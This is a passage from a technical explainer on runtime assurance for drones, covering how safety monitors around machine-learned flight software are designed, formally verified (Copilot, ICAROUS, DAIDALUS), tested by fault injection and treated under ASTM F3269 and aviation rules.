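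Both bounds assume that the assessor knows p₁ and q. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, and these are often linked. If the main system fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so trust the monitor less as well.

For example, suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to be good or poor. With good developers, p₁ would be one in 10,000 and q one in 1,000. With poor ones, p₁ would be one in 100 and q one in 10. Multiplying the average p₁ by the average q gives 2.6 in 10,000. Multiplying p₁ by q within each case and then averaging gives 5 in 10,000, nearly twice as high. This happens for the same reason as with hard and easy situations.

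Littlewood and Rushby account for this by making C large enough to cover the link. Zhao and colleagues ask for separate beliefs about the two values and assume the worst possible link between them. With the same ε, suppose an assessor is 95% sure that p₁ is below one in 100,000 and 95% sure that q is below 1%. The bound on the average probability of a joint failure is then about 5%, because both beliefs might be wrong at once. If the assessor is also certain that p₁ is no worse than one in 1,000 and q no worse than 10%, the bound falls to about five in a million. Most of the improvement comes from ruling out higher values, but evidence for such certainty is hard to find.

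### Separate sensors or a shared model

A monitor that checks a height limit is simple enough that a designer could claim it is perfect, but one that checks whether a landing site is clear needs a model of the surroundings. It can build that model from separate sensors or use the main system's model.

Jha and colleagues argue that giving a monitor its own model causes problems when the monitor has to check a whole plan. If the monitor uses conventional software, its model will probably be cruder than the main system's learned model and cause false alarms. If conventional software could produce an equally good model, the main system could use it too. If the monitor also uses machine learning, engineers have a second system that they cannot fully verify, and it will probably get less development and testing than the first. Jha and colleagues therefore prefer a monitor that shares the main system's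 model, or most of the sensors and software behind it.

The main objection to a monitor that uses the main system's model is that it shares the model's errors. If the model leaves out a person, the monitor will approve a landing on top of that person. How much this matters depends on what causes the failures. Suppose a monitor with a shared model catches every planning error but no perception errors, while one with its own sensors catches 80% of both. The second monitor misses fewer errors if perception causes more than a fifth of the total. In Guerin and colleagues' work on emergency landings, the site selection made no errors when the labels were correct, so a monitor that relied on the network's labels would have caught few errors.

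SSD was the least accurate of the first five detectors that Nagao and Machida tested, yet SSD and FCOS shared fewer errors than any other pair. A second model can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than the first. But SSD and FCOS also disagreed on 25% of objects, compared with 9% for the two YOLO detectors. A monitor that raised an alarm at every disagreement would constantly interrupt the flight, and many of the alarms would come from the monitor's own errors.

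Jha and colleagues accept that different kinds of sensor may well fail independently, but they do not expect different models that interpret the same sensor to do so. This suggests using separate sensors for simple quantities such as height and position, where a basic model is accurate enough. The choice is harder for obstacles and landing sites, and they report no experiment that would settle it. Synergistic Simplex is a compromise, since its safety layer uses a learned output only if no fault can spread between that output and the function it protects.

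### What engineers can keep separate

Using a different sensor removes only one of the possible links between a monitor and the main system.

| What to separate | Shared problem this can prevent | What can still affect both |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One blocked tube or dazzled camera | The same weather, as with the frozen angle-of-attack sensors that could outvote a good one |
| Power | A failed battery or voltage regulator | Cold that weakens both batteries |
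| Computer | A crash or an electrical fault | The same programming mistake in both copies |
| Data | Gaps or wrong labels in one training set or map | Objects that look alike to the sensor |
| Team | One group's habits and assumptions | Mistakes that most programmers tend to make |
| Specification | An ambiguous or wrong requirement | A danger that nobody foresaw |

Separate power, computers and sensors add weight, which a small drone may not be able to carry. A separate team or specification adds no weight but increases the development cost.

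Carefully developed software usually meets its requirements, and the remaining faults are often in the requirements themselves. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole aircraft is safe, instead of from the main software's requirements.

Littlewood and Rushby give the example of a crewed Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was computing the right commands but could not send them. A separate unit measured the fuel levels independently, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which could have revealed the problem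 much earlier in the flight.

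## Verifying monitors and approving them for flight

Littlewood and Rushby's bound is useful only if engineers can show that a monitor is very unlikely to be imperfect. Even a perfect monitor can implement a bad rule. An engineer who relies on a monitor therefore makes four claims, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | An example of its failure | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| The rule describes the real danger | Flight 903's monitor treated a real, fast roll as a data fault | Expert review, replay of flight logs |
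| The code carries out the rule | A loop stops one step early and skips one side of a geofence | Proof, checked code generation |
| The monitor reacts in time with the memory and processor it has | The ScanEagle's airspeed alert came only as the aircraft recovered from its first stall | Timing and memory analysis, tests on the flight computer |
| The response is safe | Watchkeeper WK043 switched to a side that was not ready to fly | Reachability analysis, flight tests |

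Reachability analysis calculates every state the aircraft could reach from a given start, allowing for a range of speeds, winds and delays. In the earlier geofence example, an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second with a 2-second delay and a 30° bank needed 111 metres to turn away. With an airspeed of 18 to 22 metres per second, a bank of 27° to 33°, a tailwind of up to 5 metres per second and a delay of up to 2 seconds, the worst combination needs 188 metres.

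A flight test on a calm day could succeed with the trigger set at 120 metres, even though the aircraft would cross the boundary in the worst case. Flight tests are still necessary because the analysis depends on a model, which assumes, for example, that the aircraft banks instantly.

### From a requirement to checked code

NASA's Copilot is a language for writing monitors as equations between streams, much like RTLola. Other NASA tools turn a written requirement into Copilot code. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues follow one requirement through the whole process in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*: if the airspeed falls below 100 metres per second in flight, the aircraft must bring it back to at least 100 within 10 seconds.

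1. The engineer writes the requirement in a restricted form of English, using a tool called FRET. It has separate fields for when the rule applies, what sets it off, which component it concerns, how long that component has and what must then be true.
2. FRET shows the engineer a diagram and a simulation of what the rule means.
3. FRET translates the rule into a temporal logic formula that refers only to the past, so a monitor can evaluate it at any moment. The formula is several lines long and would be easy to get wrong by hand.
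4. The engineer lists the input variables and defines any others. In this example, "flight" means an altitude above zero.
5. A tool called Ogma converts the formula into Copilot, which generates C code.
6. The engineer writes the function that the code calls when the aircraft breaks the rule.

The generated code has no loops or recursion and never allocates extra memory, so its running time and memory use are predictable. This makes the third claim much easier to support.

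The team tested the monitor in the X-Plane flight simulator by raising an aircraft's nose until it stalled. The alarm came on after the airspeed had been too low for 10 seconds, and it stayed on after the aircraft recovered. The code worked correctly, but the ScanEagle fell 579 feet in 12 seconds, so a similar rule would have warned its crew far too late. The alarm stays on because the formula requires the rule to have held at every moment so far. An alarm that stays on is useful as a warning that someone must clear, but it can't be used to tell when to return control to the autopilot.

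The definition of "flight" could also cause false alarms. If altitude is measured from sea level, an aircraft parked at almost any airfield counts as flying, and the alarm goes off after 10 seconds. The tools would reproduce this mistake in the C code.

Perez and colleagues also attached monitors to C code generated from two of Lockheed Martin's test models and fed the code random data. The monitors detected violations of some requirements, which agreed with earlier formal analysis. In some cases, detection took seconds where the formal tools had run out of time. However, random testing can only find violations, not show that there are none.

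### What the Copilot proof covers

A mistake in the Copilot compiler could still make the C code differ from the rule. Proving a whole compiler correct usually takes several people several years. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) instead built a tool that checks each C program after the compiler produces it. The project took just under a year.

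Their simplest example is a thermostat that averages five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18 °C and off above 21 °C. The tool, CopilotVerifier, proves three things:

1. The five stored temperatures are the same in the Copilot and C versions at the start.
2. If they are the same before a step, they are the same after it, whatever the new reading is.
3. At each step, both versions call the same functions with the same values.

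Together, the three parts show that the two versions behave identically for as long as they run. The first part takes five small proofs and the other two take 44, of which 30 check that the code never reads or writes outside its five-value array. An automatic solver completes all the proofs.

CopilotVerifier found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors. In one case, the C code returned 1 for the sign of zero, while Copilot's definition gives 0. The developers have fixed the bugs.

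The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The C compiler and the software that models its output must be correct. The proof covers code compiled without optimisation, so an engineer who turns optimisation on is relying on the compiler not to change what the code does.
- The function that responds to an alarm must not overwrite the monitor's memory.
- Rounding errors must not matter. By default, CopilotVerifier checks that both versions do the same decimal calculations in the same order, but not that the results are accurate.

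NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked this way on its drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The safety evidence combined the proof, which supported the second claim, with randomised tests of running time, memory use and crashes, which supported the third. Neither the proof nor the tests showed that the list of dangerous mode changes was complete.

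### ICAROUS and its proofs

Copilot can check code for many different rules, while ICAROUS, also from NASA, has built-in algorithms for a few particular dangers. *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, by Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues, describes the second version of ICAROUS, which monitors geofences, nearby aircraft and departures from the planned route. When it finds a conflict, it overrides the mission software until the conflict is over.

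NASA proved most of the core algorithms correct in PVS, a theorem prover in which a person guides the proof and the computer checks each step.

| Part | What NASA proved | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| PolyCARP, for geofences | The recovery point for a drone that has left its area is inside the area | The boundary has no very sharp corners, and no two separate sides almost touch |
| DAIDALUS, for traffic | A turn counts as a conflict exactly when it would bring the aircraft too close to another within the prediction time | The other aircraft keep the same speed and direction |

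For the program that chooses between responses, there is a formal definition of the language but no published proof that its choices are safe.

According to Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, two aircraft are "well clear" if they are far enough apart and will stay so for long enough. With the default settings, they stop being well clear when they are within 450 feet of each other in height and meet one of two horizontal conditions. They are either within 4,000 feet of each other, or on course to come that close with the time measure τ at 35 seconds or less. For two aircraft flying straight at each other,

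τ = (s² − D²) / (s × c)

where s is the distance between them, D is 4,000 feet and c is their closing speed. At 10,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, τ is 42 seconds, so they are still well clear. It falls to 35 seconds when they are about 8,800 feet apart. If the other aircraft suddenly turns towards the drone, DAIDALUS will include the turn in its next prediction, but the warning will be shorter.

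The ICAROUS flight tests used a much smaller safety zone, a cylinder with a radius of 12 metres. The proofs hold for a zone of any size, but they can't show that 12 metres is enough. If each drone's position is wrong by 5 metres, the true gap could be 2 metres when the measured gap is 12.

Formal analysis can reveal a problem with the rule itself. *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft* (2016) explains and corrects unexpected behaviour in the alerting logic, and the US standards body adopted the resulting recommendation. According to NASA, DAIDALUS is now in an appendix to DO-365, the US standard for detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

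### Bugs between the proof and the code

NASA's proofs cover mathematical versions of the algorithms, which programmers then translated by hand into languages such as Java and C++. In *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle (2018) compared the proved and translated versions of PolyCARP on 500 polygons with 200 test points each and found four bugs.

One bug was a loop in the Java code that stopped too early and never considered the last side of the polygon. For a test point very close to that side, the correct recovery point was 1.9 metres away, but the code returned one almost 700 metres away. A second bug appeared only with a badly formed polygon, which the software should reject in normal use. The corrected code passed every test.

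Muñoz and colleagues made a similar comparison for DAIDALUS with 95 simulated encounters, and the two versions disagreed in less than 0.1% of time steps. Their agreement is strong evidence that the translation is good, but unlike CopilotVerifier's proof, it covers only the cases tested.

The DAIDALUS proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. If two aircraft are almost exactly 4,000 feet apart, rounding could change whether they are judged well clear. In *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, Bernardes Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues generated C code for the well-clear calculations and proved a limit on its rounding error. The code gives a warning whenever rounding might have changed a decision. Some of these warnings are unnecessary, because the calculated limit is larger than the actual error.

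In one flight test, Balachandran and colleagues planned a route through two no-fly zones over road junctions, and ICAROUS took the drone around both. In another, the drone avoided a second vehicle that stayed on the ground. These tests show that the parts work together on a real aircraft, but they are too few to give a failure rate. The version tested had no monitor for battery problems. Dutle, Muñoz and colleagues (2020) describe a project to generate further monitors for ICAROUS with FRET and Copilot.

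### Testing a diagnosis

Software that diagnoses faults needs two further kinds of test. Engineers first check whether the available sensors can distinguish the faults, and then whether the software does so.

The table shows which checks would normally fail for each of four faults. The static port is the opening through which the aircraft measures the surrounding air pressure, which it uses to calculate both height and airspeed.

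| Fault | Airspeed against GPS speed | Airspeed against throttle and pitch | Barometric height against GPS height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked pitot tube | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Error in the airspeed calculation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Blocked static port | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Wrong GPS speed | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The first two faults give the same results, so no software could tell them apart using these checks alone. As in the example with two pitot tubes, a separate pressure sensor would solve this. Each of the other two faults has its own pattern, but the pattern may take time to appear. A blocked static port traps the air inside it, so its reading stays correct until the aircraft climbs or descends.

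To prove that two faults can be told apart, engineers can run two copies of a model with the same commands and a different fault in each. A program then searches for any flight in which both copies give the same readings for longer than a set time. If a complete search finds none, the sensor readings are enough to distinguish the faults within that time, provided the model is right.

Engineers then test the software by fault injection, which means introducing a known fault and checking whether the software diagnoses it correctly. They can edit a flight log, use a simulator, disconnect a part on the ground or create a harmless fault in flight, as Torens and colleagues did by taping over a camera lens. Editing a log is easiest, but the log does not show how the aircraft would have reacted to the fault. For example, a false airspeed of 70 knots made the ScanEagle pitch up, which changed every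 later reading.

The injected fault also has to behave like a real one. A frozen airspeed reading, for example, poorly imitates a blocked pitot tube, whose reading rises in a climb. The tests should also include turbulence and several faults at once. They should include faults missing from the software's model too, for which the correct diagnosis is "unknown".

### Measuring alarms

Suppose engineers inject 20 faults, each of which needs a response within 10 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm after 5 seconds for 18 of them, after 30 seconds for one, and never for the last. The aircraft then flies for 500 hours without a fault, and the monitor raises five alarms.

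| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of a fault to the alarm | 5 seconds for 18 faults, 30 seconds for one |
| Missed detections | Share of faults with no alarm before the deadline | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| False alarms per flight hour | Alarms without a fault, divided by hours of healthy flight | 5 in 500 hours, or 0.01 |
| Correct isolation | Share of detected faults for which the software names the right component | 83% if it is right about 15 of the 18 |

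One alarm came too late, even though the average delay is only 6.3 seconds. Engineers should therefore report the longest delays as well as the average.

Researchers often report accuracy instead, the share of all cases the software classifies correctly. This can be very misleading when the test data contains equal numbers of faulty and healthy cases. Suppose a detector classifies each second of flight separately and is right for 99% of faulty seconds and 99% of healthy ones. It would raise 36 false alarms per hour of healthy flight. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and lasts a minute, the detector would wrongly flag about 36,000 seconds of healthy flight for every 59 seconds of fault it caught. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate on the same flights.

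Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty about a monitor's error rates. If a monitor detects all of 20 injected faults, engineers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 14% of such faults. To be equally confident that it gives fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, they would need about 3,000 hours with no false alarms.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21; ASTM International, 2021) turns the Simplex pattern into requirements for a manufacturer. It calls the untrusted part the complex function and surrounds it with four trusted components: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

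The input manager removes or marks invalid data and checks measurements against one another before the monitor uses them. A well-designed input manager could have protected a monitor on the ScanEagle from the false airspeed.

The standard defines two limits. The outer one is the boundary of safe behaviour, and crossing it means the runtime assurance system has failed. Crossing the inner one triggers the recovery. To set the gap between them, the designer must account for all the delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

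The designer must also work out where the system can protect the aircraft. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each monitor works, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the same for the recoveries, the coverage is

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

A drone is protected only when at least one monitor and at least one recovery work. Suppose a drone's only monitor needs a GPS signal, its parachute works above 30 metres, and it can make a controlled landing in winds below 10 metres per second. With a GPS signal, the drone is protected except below 30 metres in stronger winds. F3269-21 allows use of the system only within its coverage, so the drone could not take off in those winds.

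The formula can give a misleading result when the monitors detect different dangers. A battery monitor and a geofence manoeuvre might both work in the same conditions, but turning away from a boundary does not help with a flat battery. Calculating coverage separately for each danger avoids this problem.

Several other requirements address problems seen in the accidents:

- A recovery function must have an output ready when the monitor selects it. WK043's second side would not have met this requirement.
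- The designer must detect and handle failures in the trusted components themselves.
- Switching between functions must not cause a harmful jolt.

The standard also recommends preventing rapid switching back and forth and setting an acceptable false-alarm rate, but it gives no figure for that rate.

### Why the monitor needs stronger assurance

Civil aviation has five development assurance levels, from A (the strictest) to E. They describe how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component, not how often it fails. Under F3269-21, a safety assessment determines the level, taking into account how harmful a failure of the complex function would be.

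*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement with the monitor at level A and the complex function at level C. Existing guidance allows a main system at level A to have a backup at level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels when the main system uses machine learning, because there is no agreed way to show that a neural network meets the strictest requirements.

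Neogi, Young and Dill also say, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, that a monitor needs a higher assurance level than the system it monitors. The safety argument assumes that the complex function may do anything, so the monitor and the recovery have to provide the safety that the function can't guarantee. If the monitor were no better assured than the complex function, the argument would depend on two components that nobody had shown to be reliable.

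A high assurance level does not help in choosing between responses. Neogi and colleagues propose judging a response by how much it reduces risk in flight, but warn against simply adding up the reductions for different dangers. One response might reduce the total risk more, while another prevents the only outcome that would kill someone.

### The rules in late 2026

Whether a drone needs this kind of evidence depends on where it flies and what it could hit. In the United States, the Part 107 rules cover drones under 55 pounds and normally require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. Flights out of the pilot's sight usually need a waiver.

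In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a new rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet FAA-accepted standards instead of getting a traditional certificate for each design. Badgi (2026) writes in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the rule could transform emergency response, inspection and deliveries. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with its deadline due that month.

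European operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which also supplies distances for geofence rules. EASA adopted version 2.5 in 2025. The method assigns each operation a level from I to VI, based on the risk to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and higher levels require stronger evidence. Its strictest containment requirements rule out any single failure that could take the aircraft beyond the ground buffer. A geofence monitor independent of the autopilot is one way to meet them.

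Rules for machine learning are less settled. EASA published its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. The joint standard covers how developers specify, train and test the learned component, whereas F3269-21 covers how to limit the damage that component can do. Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the objectives proposed so far dealt mainly with the development process and less with how to design the system around the component.

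### Does the burden only move?

The case for runtime assurance is that a monitor can be much easier to verify than the function it guards. Runtime assurance lets a manufacturer use parts from other industries, or software too complex for traditional approval. The manufacturer can also update a neural network after approval with little change to the certification, as long as the monitor and recovery still work. Testing every new version of the network to the strictest standard would be far more expensive and might not be possible.

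A system of this kind already flies on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, pulls away and then returns control. The pilot is the complex function here, and the monitor can use a simple rule because the aircraft has a map of the terrain and can predict its own path. The designers still had to choose the trigger carefully, because pulling away too early would interfere with the pilot.

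The opposing argument is that the difficult work often shifts to the monitor. Fenn and colleagues note that simple range checks may not show whether a learned component's output is safe, and that a more capable monitor is harder to verify. The aircraft also needs a safe response in every situation the monitor covers. If the aircraft has several monitors, F3269-21 requires another trusted component to choose between their recommendations. *Runtime Verification with Ogma* adds that failures and delays in the monitoring software can affect other systems and threaten the mission.

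How much of the verification burden shifts to the monitor depends on the danger. An engineer can describe a geofence as a polygon, prove the calculations correct and test the turn away from the boundary. In that case, a small amount of verified software can replace a proof about a neural network. Nobody has an equally exact rule for whether a landing site is clear of people, so a monitor for that task may itself be a learned system that nobody can fully verify, which is the problem Jha and colleagues raised.
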